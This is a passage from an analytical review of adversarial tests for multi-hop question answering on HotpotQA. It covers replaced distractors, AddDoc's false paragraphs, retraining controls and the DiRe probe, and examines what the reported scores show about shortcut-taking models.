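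Splitting the question helps against new distractors because the second sub-question names the bridge entity. If a model mainly looks for a company that developed a game, a paragraph about some other game and its developer can mislead it on the original question, but is unlikely to once the question names the game. Likewise, a paragraph about another animal with a former name won't mislead the model if the question asks for the former name of the bonobo.

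DecompRC still lost 11.50 points, and much of that loss seems to come from the parts that learned from HotpotQA's harder questions, including the scorer and the reader for unsplit questions. In the code that Min, Zhong and colleagues (2019) released, that reader is the same fully trained BERT that lost 22.40 points when used alone. The single-hop version of DecompRC has no scorer and takes the answer with the highest confidence. It was 8.84 points behind the full system on the original distractors but only 0.77 behind on the new ones.

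Distractors can also affect the first sub-question. In a separate experiment, people answered the sub-questions of 50 bridging questions without seeing the originals, and scored 72.67 F1. Three of the 15 failures happened because the first sub-question had several possible answers. In one, it asked only for a post-season college football game, and the paragraphs described more than one. The full question would have identified the game because it mentions an animal race that takes place at only one of them. Adding a distractor about another such game would make this mistake more likely, even for a system that actually works in two steps.

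Even a good multi-hop reader might score slightly lower in this test, though a perfect one would not. Jia and Liang had tested people on their added sentences, but neither team tested people on the new distractors, so there is no human score for judging how much harder the questions had become.

### Selecting the distractors that fool the model

Min, Wallace and colleagues had found that 35% of bridge questions were answerable from one paragraph because of weak distractors, so they tested whether an automatic method could find better ones. For each question, they took the 50 opening paragraphs from Wikipedia with the highest TF-IDF similarity. They ran single-paragraph BERT on each and kept the eight it rated most likely to contain the answer, which were those with the lowest y_empty, the score for "no answer here". About 10% of the selected paragraphs were also original distractors.

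BERT's F1 dropped from 67.08 to 46.84 when other Wikipedia paragraphs replaced the original distractors. It dropped to 40.73 when the replacements also had to match the type of the gold paragraphs, so that a question about a person would come with distractors about people.

It helps to work out what this kind of selection does to this kind of model. BERT takes its answer from the paragraph with the lowest y_empty. If g is the lower of the two gold paragraphs' scores and d₁ to d₈ are the distractors' scores, the model answers from a gold paragraph only when

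g < min(d₁, …, d₈)

Only the strongest of the eight distractors matters. The strongest distractor has the lowest score, so selecting the eight lowest-scoring paragraphs from 50 candidates always keeps the strongest of the 50. These eight are therefore exactly as hard as all 50 together for the model whose scores were used to select them.

### Why the plain re-draw hurt more

The plain re-draw's score of 44.68 is therefore surprising, because it is 2.16 points lower than the score on paragraphs that the researchers had selected for their power to mislead the same network. If the re-drawn paragraphs were among the same 50 candidates, they could not have led BERT away from the gold paragraphs more often than the selected ones did. The type-matched result has the same problem. The score fell by another six points, even though removing candidates from a list can't make the most misleading one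 any more misleading.

Neither paper discusses this, so any explanation is inference. Some of the selected distractors may have contained the right answer. Ralph Hefferline taught at Columbia University, so a paragraph about any other institution in New York would give BERT the right city, and it would be marked correct without using the gold paragraphs. The selection favoured paragraphs that seemed to contain an answer, which are the most likely to have this effect. The plain re-draw may have excluded paragraphs containing the right answer, if the researchers kept the answer the same by rejecting every paragraph that mentioned it. Type matching could also have removed some. For the Hefferline question, whose gold paragraphs are about a professor and a university, it might remove a paragraph about New York itself.

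The two teams may also have drawn on different pools of text. Copies of Wikipedia from different years differ in content, and programs for extracting paragraphs differ in how they treat brackets, accents and spacing. A network trained on hundreds of thousands of HotpotQA's distractors might be sensitive to such details. If so, they account for part of the 22.40 points, independently of reasoning or the subject of the paragraphs. Type matching may also have changed the pool, if the researchers had to add candidates to reach eight of the right type.

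Eight ordinary search results lowered the score at least as much as the selected paragraphs did, so a drop of 20 points does not show that the selected paragraphs were especially misleading.

### Retraining on the selected distractors

Min, Wallace and colleagues then ran a retraining control: they trained the model on the new kind of distractor and tested it again. They applied the same selection to the training questions, trained single-paragraph BERT on the result, and got these F1 scores:

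| Tested on | Trained on original distractors | Trained on selected distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original distractors | 67.08 | 59.12 |
| Selected distractors | 46.84 | 60.10 |
| Selected distractors of matching type | 40.73 | 58.42 |

The first model's score fell 20.24 points, from 67.08 to 46.84, when the distractors changed. Retraining raised the score to 60.10, recovering 13.26 points, so about two thirds of the fall was due to unfamiliarity with the new distractors. The remaining 6.98 points are the difference between two models that were each tested on the kind of distractor they had trained on. With matching types, retraining recovered almost the same proportion, 17.69 of 26.35 points (67%).

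Single-paragraph BERT can't combine paragraphs, however long it trains, so it recovered all 13.26 points without reasoning from one paragraph to another. With most models, a recovery like this would be ambiguous, because training on harder distractors might have taught the model to combine paragraphs. Here, it shows that the selected distractors still left most of the questions answerable from one paragraph, and Min, Wallace and colleagues therefore call them insufficient.

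The retrained model probably came to rely on finer cues. When every distractor contains a plausible answer, looking for a plausible answer is no longer enough, but the model can still use details of the question to narrow the choice. For the Corliss Archer question, type matching guarantees that the distractors are about people, but not that any of them is about an *actress* who held a government position. A single paragraph about such a person would still stand out.

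A rough calculation also suggests that many weak questions may have stayed weak. Bridge questions make up about four fifths of the development set, so the 35% with weak distractors are about 28% of all questions. If the new distractors had left the model guessing between two candidates on each of these, its overall score would have fallen by about 10 points if it had been scoring 69 on them, its average for bridge questions, and by 14 if it had been getting them all right. After retraining, its score was only 7 points lower. However, the 35% comes from a sample of only 100 questions, and at the low end of its range most of this discrepancy disappears.

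The retrained model scored 59.12 on the original distractors, 7.96 points lower than the first model, but its results hardly depended on the distractors, with all three scores between 58 and 61. About eight of the first model's 67 points may have come from cues that worked only with HotpotQA's own distractors and that the retrained model had no reason to learn. The selected paragraphs may also have been worse training material, especially if some of them contained acceptable answers that the training labels marked as wrong.

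### Recovery on other challenge sets

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a general way to interpret such results. They train a model on the original data, train it a little further on examples from the harder test, and then test it on both. If it does well on both, the original training data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the weakness lies in the model. If the score on the original test drops, the two datasets conflict in some way, and a pattern that helps the model on one misleads it on the other.

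BiDAF was trained further on only 400 of Jia and Liang's SQuAD paragraphs with misleading sentences. This closed more than 60% of the gap between its scores on the original and misleading tests, but its performance on ordinary SQuAD fell by 7%. Min, Wallace and colleagues got a similar result on HotpotQA, where retraining recovered about two thirds of the gap and lowered the score on the original test by eight points. However, they retrained on a whole training set, which gives a model many more chances to learn quirks in how the distractors were selected.

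A model can recover its score by learning such quirks alone. One of the tests Liu and colleagues examined was meant to measure reasoning about numbers. A model closed its whole performance gap on this test after training on 100 examples, far too few to learn arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that 35% of the test's examples contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the same correct label. Three simple rules were enough to score above 80%.

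### Distractors selected against the old model

Two thirds is more likely to be too high than too low as an estimate of the share due to unfamiliarity. The researchers selected the distractors using the first model's y_empty scores, and retraining changed those scores. The eight paragraphs that were hardest for the first model are not necessarily the hardest for the retrained one, and some of the 42 paragraphs left out might have been harder for it. A fair comparison would have required selecting again with the retrained model, which would presumably have scored lower than 60.10. Some of the 13.26 points may therefore reflect the use of distractors that were not chosen to be hard for the retrained model.

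The same problem is well documented for tests that select questions instead of distractors. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 models to filter the easy questions out of four language-understanding datasets, then ranked all 18 on the questions that remained. Stronger filtering models made the tests harder for nearly all the models. On one dataset, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model was used as the filter. But a model usually fell several places in the ranking, and never rose, when it was tested on questions left by its own filtering.

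In these experiments, the copy of a model that took the test and the copy that did the filtering were trained separately. The handicap persisted, apparently because both copies started from the same pretrained network. By analogy, the retrained BERT may have kept some of the old one's weaknesses, and a different network might have been misled less by the selected distractors than either was. Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a test's difficulty with the model that helped to build it, which is how the drop to 46.84 was measured.

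The plain re-draw does not have this problem, because it does not use any of the tested models to choose the paragraphs. This makes it the fairer of the two tests for comparing systems.

### Five hundred paragraphs

Adding more distractors, rather than better ones, does not force multi-hop reasoning either. In open-domain experiments, Min, Wallace and colleagues gave single-paragraph BERT the 500 paragraphs that TF-IDF ranked highest for each question. It scored only 39.12 F1, mainly because the search often missed the gold paragraphs. Adding the two gold paragraphs to the 500 raised the score to 53.12.

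The 53.12 is higher than the 46.84 the model got with eight selected distractors, even though a list of 500 should contain the top 50 and be at least as hard. The difference is most likely due to training. For the open-domain setting, the researchers had trained the model further on wrong paragraphs from the search, retrieving 30 per question and using the eight with the lowest y_empty. The selected distractors were chosen in nearly the same way. The 53.12 is therefore better compared with the retrained model's 60.10. On that comparison, going from eight selected distractors to 500 unselected ones lowered the score by about seven points.

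Seven points is a small change for so many paragraphs. Min, Wallace and colleagues suspect that TF-IDF is the reason. Even a very long list of results for the bonobo question may contain few paragraphs about animals. A long list is also more likely to include a paragraph that mentions the right answer.

### Later models on the re-drawn paragraphs

The re-drawn distractors from the DecompRC paper became a test for other systems, and Mavi and colleagues describe it in their survey as one of the adversarial evaluations for HotpotQA. The most useful set of later results is in *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering* (2020). Its baseline is a single-paragraph model like BERT, but built on the larger version of RoBERTa, a stronger successor. The F1 scores on HotpotQA's development questions were:

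| Model | Original distractors | Re-drawn distractors | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, single-hop training only | 66.7 | 66.5 | 0.2 |
| RoBERTa, trained on all of HotpotQA's training set | 77.0 | 67.1 | 9.9 |
| RoBERTa with ONUS sub-questions and answers | 80.1 | 77.1 | 3.0 |
| RoBERTa with DecompRC sub-questions and answers | 79.8 | 77.7 | 2.1 |
| SAE | 80.2 | 62.6 | 17.6 |
| HGN | 82.2 | 76.1 | 6.1 |

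The first row is strong evidence that the new paragraphs are not harder in themselves. A capable model that had never trained on HotpotQA's multi-hop questions lost only 0.2 points when given the new paragraphs, while the fully trained RoBERTa lost 9.9. Nearly all of RoBERTa's drop must therefore come from what the extra training had taught it. That training raised the score by 10.3 points with the original distractors but by only 0.6 with the new ones. BERT also lost the benefit of the extra training, which lowered its score when the new distractors were used.

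RoBERTa's loss was still less than half of BERT's 22.40, likely in part because RoBERTa is better at reading comprehension. Its training also differed from BERT's by including questions from SQuAD 2, a version of SQuAD in which some questions have no answer in their paragraph. Such questions give a model practice in rejecting plausible paragraphs, which a single-paragraph model needs to do when the distractors change. The published scores don't separate the two effects.

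ONUS learns to split questions into sub-questions without any examples split by people. A separate model answers the sub-questions, and RoBERTa then gets the original question, the sub-questions and the sentences that contain their answers. RoBERTa still reads one paragraph at a time, but the added sentence or two from elsewhere lets it combine facts from different paragraphs. This raised its score by 3.1 points on the original distractors and by 10.0 points on the re-drawn ones.

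The answer sentences seem to matter more than splitting the question into sub-questions. In an experiment on the original distractors, RoBERTa gained nothing from sub-questions without answers (76.9), but scored 80.2 with the answer sentences and no sub-questions. Nobody reports the same comparison for the set with re-drawn distractors, so the answer sentences are only a likely explanation of the robustness there.

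SAE and HGN were among the leading systems of the time. Both use information from several paragraphs, and both learned from HotpotQA's labels for supporting sentences. They were two points apart on the original distractors, but HGN was ahead by 13.5 on the re-drawn ones, though HGN's score on the new ones is approximate because the copies of Wikipedia didn't match. SAE scored 62.6, below even the RoBERTa model that had trained only on single-hop questions and could not combine paragraphs. A design that allows multi-hop reasoning evidently did not make SAE robust. SAE may have failed before any reasoning began, because it first selects which paragraphs to read, and a selector trained on the old distractors could easily choose badly among new ones.

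More recent work tests prompted language models. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), for example, tests them on HotpotQA with different mixtures of hard, easy and random distractors. Among the systems of 2019 and 2020, the retraining control exists only for single-paragraph BERT, and only for the selected distractors. Nobody in these studies retrained SAE or HGN on re-drawn paragraphs, so it is unclear how much of SAE's 17.6-point loss brief retraining would have recovered.

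## Adding false paragraphs that fit the shortcut

The replacement distractors in those two tests were real Wikipedia paragraphs, so whether any of them could mislead a model on a given question depended partly on luck. Jiang and Bansal instead wrote a program, AddDoc, that builds false paragraphs for each bridge question. These paragraphs contain a wrong answer that fits the shortcut, but a reader who follows both steps has no reason to choose it.

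### How AddDoc builds a false paragraph

The paper's main example asks where the company that Sachin Warrier worked for as a software engineer has its headquarters. One gold paragraph describes Warrier, a singer who used to work for Tata Consultancy Services. The other describes the company and gives its headquarters as Mumbai, in the state of Maharashtra. None of the distractors mentions a headquarters, so a model can find "Mumbai" by looking for that word and ignoring Warrier. AddDoc removes this shortcut in five steps:

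1. It copies the gold paragraph that contains the answer, here the one about the company. The copy keeps the words that the shortcut depends on, so a search for a headquarters now leads to two paragraphs instead of one.
2. It replaces the answer with a similar word. GloVe, a table that gives each word a list of numbers, places words with similar uses close together. AddDoc picks "Delhi" from the ten words closest to "Mumbai", which usually keeps the fake answer the same type as the real one. It rejects any word that shares more than three letters in a row with the original, since that might be a variant of the right answer. If no word passes, it takes an answer from another question.
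3. It replaces the title. With only the answer changed, the copy would place Tata Consultancy Services in Delhi, and the question would have two defensible answers. AddDoc therefore swaps the company's name for a random title from the development set, here "Valencia Street Circuit". If the copy also mentions the title of the other gold paragraph, AddDoc replaces that too.
4. It adds a real paragraph that contains the new title. Otherwise a model could learn to reject any paragraph whose title appears nowhere else in the context.
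5. It removes an original distractor for every paragraph it adds. The total stays at ten, so a longer context can't explain a lower score.

The resulting paragraph describes an Indian IT company called Valencia Street Circuit Limited, headquartered in "Delhi, Maharashtra". Warrier never worked there, so the right answer is still Mumbai.

AddDoc doesn't use any model's scores, so it isn't biased against one particular model, as Min and colleagues' selection was.

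However, steps 4 and 5 are hard to reconcile with the number of false paragraphs. In the main test, AddDoc makes four false paragraphs for each gold paragraph that contains the answer. If each comes with a real paragraph to balance its title, the new paragraphs fill all eight distractor places. A harder version has eight false paragraphs, which leaves no room for balancing ones. Jiang and Bansal don't explain how they dealt with this.

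### Why the scores are exact match

For longer answers, AddDoc changes only one word. In the question about Kasper Schmeichel's father, "World's Best Goalkeeper" becomes "World's Best Defender". A model that gives the fake answer still has two of three words right, so its F1 on that question is 0.67, while its EM is 0. For this reason, Jiang and Bansal report EM, but they add that F1 shows the same overall trends.

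### One pass or two

Their baseline is the kind of network that Yang and colleagues first tested on HotpotQA. It reads all ten paragraphs as one long text, so unlike single-paragraph BERT it could in principle combine them. Jiang and Bansal call it single-hop because it matches the question against the text only once. For every question word s and every word j in the paragraphs, it calculates a similarity M_sj. Part of the network then rates word j by its best match,

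m_j = max_s M_sj

which means that a word can get a high rating by matching any part of the question.

Jiang and Bansal also built a two-hop model, which goes through the question twice. On each pass i, a component called the control unit gives every question word a weight w_is. The weights add up to 1, and the rating becomes

m_ij = Σ_s w_is M_sj

The weights should favour the words about Warrier's employer on the first pass and the words about a headquarters on the second. The control unit passes information from the first pass to the second. To encourage this further, the researchers trained the model to find the bridge entity after the first pass. HotpotQA doesn't label bridge entities, so they assumed the bridge entity was the title of one of the gold paragraphs, which they found to be true in most examples.

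They trained each model with and without supporting-fact supervision, in which a model also learns to mark the sentences that HotpotQA labels as evidence. These are the EM scores on the development questions:

| Model | Original distractors | AddDoc | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop | 42.32 | 26.67 | 15.65 | 63% |
| One-hop, supporting-fact supervision | 43.12 | 34.00 | 9.12 | 79% |
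| Two-hop | 47.68 | 34.71 | 12.97 | 73% |
| Two-hop, supporting-fact supervision | 46.41 | 32.30 | 14.11 | 70% |

These averages understate the effect on bridge questions because they include the unaltered comparison questions. If the one-hop model's score on comparison questions stayed the same, its score on bridge questions fell by nearly 20 points.

The two-hop model scored eight points higher than the one-hop model on the AddDoc questions, and Jiang and Bansal conclude that it is more robust. But the two-hop model had also trained on bridge entities, which the one-hop model had not. Its lead was only 0.71 points over the one-hop model that had learned to mark evidence sentences. This one-hop model also lost fewer points than either version of the two-hop model, so learning to mark evidence improved robustness at least as much as adding a second hop.

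It is unclear why supporting-fact supervision made the two-hop model slightly worse. Jiang and Bansal suggest that the model scored higher without this supervision because it overfitted to predicting answers. That could explain its score on the original questions, but an overfitted model should do worse on altered questions, and the model without supervision did better on those too.

### Adversarial training

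Jiang and Bansal then ran a retraining control. They made AddDoc versions of the training questions, with fake titles and answers taken from the training set, and added a random 40% of them to the ordinary training data. The retrained models got these EM scores:

| Model | Original distractors | AddDoc |
|---|---|---|
| One-hop | 41.55 | 37.65 |
| One-hop, supporting-fact supervision | 45.12 | 44.65 |
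| Two-hop | 45.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-hop, supporting-fact supervision | 47.08 | 46.87 |

The one-hop model regained 70% of the points it had lost, about the same proportion as single-paragraph BERT regained on its selected distractors. With supporting-fact supervision, both models regained all the points they had lost. With this supervision, the one-hop model scored 44.65 on the AddDoc questions, higher than it had scored on the original questions before retraining. In their introduction, Jiang and Bansal describe this result as still poor compared with the model's ordinary score, because a single-hop model is not well suited to multi-hop reasoning. Their table doesn't support that description, because the remaining gap is less than half a point.

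They also removed parts of the two-hop model to see what each contributed. After adversarial training, the control unit added only 0.40 points on the AddDoc questions. Without training on bridge entities, the two-hop model scored 37.37, slightly below the one-hop model's 37.65. A second pass therefore helped little unless the training data also showed the model which bridge entity to find on the first.

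Placing the false paragraphs at the start of the context hardly changed the retrained models' scores. Jia and Liang's retrained model had failed a similar test, but Jiang and Bansal had inserted their false paragraphs at random positions during training. Using eight false paragraphs instead of four lowered the retrained models' scores by 1.2 to 3.5 points.

### Did the false paragraphs cause the errors?

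A false paragraph is a fair test only if it doesn't create a second right answer. AddDoc changes titles to break the connection between the false copy and the other gold paragraph, but the two might still be connected through some other name. Jiang and Bansal read 50 altered questions and found no contradictions. A sample of 50 can't rule out a true contradiction rate of about 6%, but even that would be too low to explain a loss of 15.65 points.

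The one-hop model with supporting-fact supervision answered some questions correctly with the original distractors but got them wrong with the new ones. In 96.3% of these failures, its answer overlapped a false paragraph. After adversarial training, the figure was 95.4%.

This matters because AddDoc also replaces familiar distractors, so some of the loss might be due to unfamiliar text, as it was for single-paragraph BERT. But if four of the eight non-gold paragraphs are false, a model that chose among the eight at random would select a false one only half the time.

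The 96.3% includes some accidental overlaps. The model predicts the start and end of its answer separately, and one false paragraph can affect the start while another affects the end. Some answers began in one paragraph and ended several paragraphs later, and an answer that long will often overlap a false paragraph by chance.

### Questions that AddDoc can't repair

AddDoc doesn't help when one paragraph identifies the right answer by itself, as in the question about the producers of Jennifer Kent's debut, *The Babadook*. If a false copy of that paragraph keeps Kent's name but changes the film and the producers, the context contradicts itself by giving her two debut films. If the copy changes her name as well, a model can reject it by matching the name in the question. The model that Jiang and Bansal tested still answered the question correctly.

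The same applies to the questions that Min and colleagues classed as having redundant evidence. The loss on AddDoc therefore measures how often the model depends on shortcuts that a false copy can block, not how often it takes shortcuts of any kind.

### Other systems on the same data

The largest loss came from a system that selects paragraphs instead of answers. *Interpretability and Robustness for Multi-Hop QA* (Bansal, 2019), a set of conference slides, reports that a BERT model picked exactly the two gold paragraphs out of ten for 89.44% of questions with the original distractors and 44.67% with AddDoc's. After adversarial training, it reached 80.14%. This fits the suspicion that systems such as SAE, which also select paragraphs first, can fail before any reasoning begins.

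Scores fell less for systems with more explicit steps. In *Self-Assembling Modular Networks for Interpretable Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2019), Jiang and Bansal replaced the fixed two passes with small networks that the system chooses between. One finds an entity, another uses that entity to search again, and a third compares two things. The system's score fell from 50.13 to 44.70 EM, and after adversarial training it was 49.25. This system, too, was trained on bridge entities, so the modules may not account for all of its robustness.

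In *Ask to Understand*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2022) tested DFGN, a BERT-based system that connects entities mentioned in the same sentence. With false paragraphs added, its EM fell from 55.66 to 48.08. They then trained a version that also generated the two simpler questions that make up each HotpotQA question, and its EM fell from 57.79 to 52.34. The extra task reduced the loss by about two points.

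Li and colleagues also report F1 scores, which give partial credit. DFGN lost 7.58 points of EM and 8.06 of F1, so partial credit did not make the loss smaller, at least for this system.

### Can a model recognise the false paragraphs?

A retrained model can recover its score either by learning to follow the link from Warrier to his employer or by learning to recognize AddDoc's paragraphs and ignore them.

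Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) object in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* that the paragraphs are isolated, with no explicit reference, such as a shared name, to the rest of the context. This slightly overstates how isolated AddDoc's paragraphs are. Step 4 adds a paragraph that shares the false title, and other names can remain after the copying. In Bansal's slides, the false version of Peter Schmeichel is a Danish footballer called "R. Kelly Schmeichel", who still shares a surname with Kasper.

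The underlying worry is harder to answer because a paragraph that mentions the Valencia Street Circuit repeats the false title but doesn't connect it to Warrier or to an IT company. The false paragraphs also look odd, since Delhi is not in Maharashtra and a street circuit is not a software firm. In an example from Li and colleagues, the right answer is YG Entertainment, the company that formed a South Korean boy group, and the false paragraphs credit similar groups to "YG Arthur" and "YG Republic". A model with some knowledge of the world, or of which names usually go together, could learn to reject such text without reading any other paragraph.

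Jiang and Bansal foresaw a narrower version of this problem. They trained models without the balancing paragraphs and then tested them with those paragraphs included. The models did equally well, so they had apparently not learned to reject titles that occur only once. This is good evidence about titles, but it doesn't cover the other oddities. Yet in the published abstract, as reproduced on the Hugging Face page for *Adversarial-MultiHopQA*, a public copy of the data, Jiang and Bansal attribute the improvements to "robust multi-hop reasoning skills" and not to new shortcuts. A check on titles alone can't establish that. Bansal is more cautious in the slides, asking whether a model that is robust to one kind of attack might still fail on others.

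A rough calculation suggests that models could tell some false paragraphs from real ones even without adversarial training. If the one-hop model with supporting-fact supervision couldn't distinguish the real paragraph from its four copies, it would choose the real one about one time in five, and its EM on bridge questions would fall from about 43 to below 9. Its actual EM on these questions was about 31, assuming its score on comparison questions didn't change. Some of the difference must come from questions like the one about *The Babadook*, some may come from following the link, and the rest could come from oddities in the false text.

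Hiding Warrier's paragraph would help separate these explanations. Without it, nothing in the context connects the question to Tata Consultancy Services, so a model that still chose Mumbai over Delhi would have to be using prior knowledge or something within the paragraphs themselves. Jiang and Bansal don't report such a test, but Trivedi and colleagues found that a model that never had both gold paragraphs together could still reach 47 F1 on AddDoc data, scored on answers and supporting sentences together, against 36 on data they had altered by removing evidence. A model can therefore get much of the AddDoc score without combining the two paragraphs, so a full recovery after retraining is weak evidence of multi-hop reasoning.

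The objection doesn't undermine the original finding of losses. A model with ordinary training had never seen an AddDoc paragraph, and if these paragraphs are easy to recognise, it is more striking that they misled the model so often. But Bhuiya and colleagues found no such loss when they gave AddDoc paragraphs to prompted language models.

### Attacking one step at a time

Ding and colleagues (2021) built false text from the reasoning chain. Their method represents the context as a graph and traces a path from an entity in the question to the answer. It then matches each part of the question to a step on that path, changes the part for one chosen step, and turns the result into a distracting sentence. For the Warrier question, the method could change the first step by describing another singer's employer, or the second by giving the location of something other than a headquarters. Attacking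 a chosen step can show which part of a question a model neglects, while AddDoc mainly tests whether a model skips the first step, because it always copies the paragraph with the answer.

Ding and colleagues tested three models on HotpotQA, and the added sentences reduced the models' performance. Bhuiya and colleagues point out that the attack adds only one sentence and that its code and data are not public. Other researchers therefore can't easily run it on newer models, though they can easily run AddDoc.

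More recent false paragraphs keep more of the chain intact. In *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), a large language model wrote distractors that share entities, relations or answer types with the real chain but lead to a wrong conclusion. The researchers used these distractors to train another language model on questions from HotpotQA and two similar benchmarks. A language model can write a believable paragraph about an IT company in Delhi without the mismatched names that word replacement leaves. The paragraph can also accidentally support a second answer, so the researchers discarded any distractor that contained the right answer or made the question ambiguous.

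## Tests that remove a paragraph or change the question

A model may do worse with new distractors because it has lost a shortcut or because the text is unfamiliar, and these causes are hard to separate. Some researchers avoided this problem by keeping the original distractors and instead removing a gold paragraph or changing the question.

### The DiRe probe

Single-paragraph BERT had shown that a model can score well on HotpotQA without combining information from different paragraphs. Trivedi and colleagues wanted to estimate how much of the score also comes from this behaviour in models that read all ten paragraphs together. They call it disconnected reasoning, in which a model processes parts of the evidence separately and combines only the outputs to reach an answer.

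Their example asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. One gold paragraph dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and the other dates India's independence to the same year. A reader should use the year from the first paragraph to find the country in the second. But only one paragraph mentions a country becoming independent, so a model can choose India without knowing when the Cold War began. It can also get full marks for the supporting evidence, because only one paragraph mentions the Cold War and the model can find it separately.

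The DiRe probe (short for "disconnected reasoning") takes the ten paragraphs C, which include the gold paragraphs f₁ and f₂, and runs the model twice:

1. Remove f₂. Record the model's answer a₁ and its confidence s(a₁).
2. Put f₂ back and remove f₁. Record a₂ and s(a₂).
3. Keep the answer with the higher confidence.

If A is the right answer, the model meets the DiRe condition when

argmax_{a ∈ {a₁, a₂}} s(a) = A

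It has then answered correctly without ever having both gold paragraphs at once. To turn this into a score, let m(q) be the model's F1 on question q with all ten paragraphs, and p(q) the F1 of the answer kept in step 3. The conditional score is

DiRe = average over all questions of min(m(q), p(q))

Because of the minimum, a model gets no credit in the probe for a question it answered wrongly in the ordinary test. The DiRe score is therefore part of the ordinary score, and Trivedi and colleagues attribute the rest to combining facts, which they call "multifact reasoning".

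Here is the Cold War question worked through with invented confidences:

| Input | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All ten paragraphs | India | 0.9 |
| Without the India paragraph | A country from a distractor | 0.3 |
| Without the Cold War paragraph | India | 0.8 |

Step 3 keeps "India", so m(q) and p(q) are both 1, and the whole point counts as disconnected. If the last confidence had been 0.2, step 3 would have kept the wrong country, p(q) would be 0, and the point would count as multifact reasoning, even though India was still the model's top answer without the Cold War paragraph. So the result depends partly on whether a model's confidence is comparable between the two runs.

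Each HotpotQA question has two gold paragraphs, so there is only one way to divide them. With n supporting facts, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide them into two groups. The probe tries them all because a model might properly combine two of three facts but find the third from a cue, and the wrong division would hide this.

### XLNet and a much simpler model

Trivedi and colleagues tested XLNet, a language model from the same period as BERT that can read all ten paragraphs as one text. They compared it with their rebuilt version of HotpotQA's first model. XLNet scored 71.9 F1 on answers, and the simpler model scored 60.2.

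Of XLNet's 71.9 points, 54.4 were disconnected, meaning they did not depend on having both gold paragraphs, and the other 17.5 came from combining facts. The simpler model earned about as many points from combining facts, so nearly all of XLNet's lead came from disconnected points. Similarly, on the joint score, which also required identifying the supporting paragraphs, XLNet led by 14 points, but only 3 of them counted as multifact reasoning.

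Inputs with a missing gold paragraph are unfamiliar to a model that has always been given two. To check whether this affected the results, the researchers also trained both models briefly on 1% and on 5% of the probe's inputs, following the method Liu, Schwartz and Smith proposed for challenge sets. The results hardly changed.

They also ran a sanity check with a version of XLNet that scores one paragraph at a time. This single-fact model got almost the same score on the probe as on the ordinary test. Removing a paragraph does not change the score of any other paragraph, and every paragraph is present in at least one of the two runs. The paragraph that scores highest among all ten therefore also scores highest in at least one run, and nothing in the other run scores higher. So the probe does detect a model that can only use disconnected reasoning, but this doesn't show that every point a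 model scores on the probe comes from disconnected reasoning.

The single-fact model scored 67.4 F1 on the ordinary test, only 4.5 points below the full XLNet, so a model that works on one paragraph at a time could probably also have scored many of the 17.5 "multifact" points.

A model can also score well on supporting evidence without ever seeing two gold paragraphs together. When the researchers trained XLNet fully on the probe's inputs, which keep those paragraphs apart, it scored 59.8 F1 on answers, 75.7 on supporting sentences and 91.2 on supporting paragraphs.

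Guo, Gong and Lai (2022), in *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, ran the probe on BERT, XLNet, DFGN and HGN. The models scored between 71.7 and 76.2 F1 on the ordinary test and between 44.5 and 50.3 on the probe, and each dropped by 26 or 27 points. The first study found a smaller drop of 17.5 points, but it used different systems (the XLNet in the 2022 study scored 4.3 points higher on the ordinary test), so the agreement among the four models matters more than the exact size of the drop.

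### What else the probe counts as disconnected

Trivedi and colleagues point out that their probe wrongly penalizes a model that learned one of the facts in training. For example, a model may have learned that the Cold War began in 1947. With the Cold War paragraph removed, it can still connect that year to India's independence, which is the reasoning the question was meant to test, but the probe counts the answer as disconnected reasoning. The problem gets worse as models learn more facts in training.

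Lucky guesses also raise the DiRe score. About a fifth of the questions are comparison questions, most with two possible answers. If a model answered all of these correctly with both paragraphs and guessed when one was missing, the guesses would add about ten points.

A more basic objection is that a model may combine two paragraphs when it has both and rely on a cue when it doesn't. In the experiment by Min, Wallace and colleagues, for example, graduate students without one of the gold paragraphs scored only about five points lower than those with all ten paragraphs. By the logic of the probe, only these five points would count as combining facts, but hardly anyone would conclude that the students with all ten had not followed the links between paragraphs. It is safer to say that 17.5 of XLNet's points *depended* on having both gold paragraphs. XLNet may also have combined facts to earn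 some of the other 54.4, although it did not need to.

Distractor replacement can help with this objection, because a model that follows the links between paragraphs and uses a cue only when it has to should keep its score when the distractors change. The probe also identifies questions that distractor replacement misses. For example, new distractors make no difference to the Kaiser Ventures question, but a model that still answers it after a gold paragraph is removed did not need that paragraph.

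HGN kept about 93% of its F1 on the re-drawn distractors and 64% on the probe. The two tests used different versions of HGN, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, a system can be robust to new distractors while getting most of its points without needing both gold paragraphs.

### The answer paragraph by itself

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Do Multi-hop Readers Dream of Reasoning Chains?*, removed the distractors. When they trained and tested BERT on bridge questions with only the gold paragraph that contains the answer, it scored 77.86 F1. When they trained and tested it with both gold paragraphs, in the order of the reasoning, it scored 79.15. HotpotQA's first model improved even less, from 70.00 to 70.75.

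Each model had trained on the kind of input it was tested on, so unfamiliar input can't explain these results. But the set-up also makes the first paragraph much less useful. In the Hefferline question, the psychologist's paragraph shows which of several universities to look up. When the context contains only one university, even a perfect multi-hop model would gain little from that paragraph.

The first paragraph can still help a model. Wang and colleagues added a component that compares the answer paragraph with the question and with the other gold paragraph, then merges the results. With this addition, HotpotQA's first model scored 74.26. The same enlarged model scored 70.23 when given two copies of the answer paragraph, so the gain came from information in the other paragraph that the original model had not used.

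### Asking whether the evidence is sufficient

If a model ignores one gold paragraph when it answers, it should also fail to notice when that paragraph is missing. Trivedi and colleagues built a harder version of HotpotQA on this idea. Each question comes with three sets of nine paragraphs:

| Paragraph removed | Correct label | Also required |
|---|---|---|
| First gold paragraph | Insufficient | Nothing |
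| Second gold paragraph | Insufficient | Nothing |
| One distractor | Sufficient | The answer, and the supporting evidence if scored |

A model scores zero on a question unless it labels all three sets correctly, so a model that always chooses "sufficient" scores zero. If it labels all three correctly, it gets its ordinary score on the third set.

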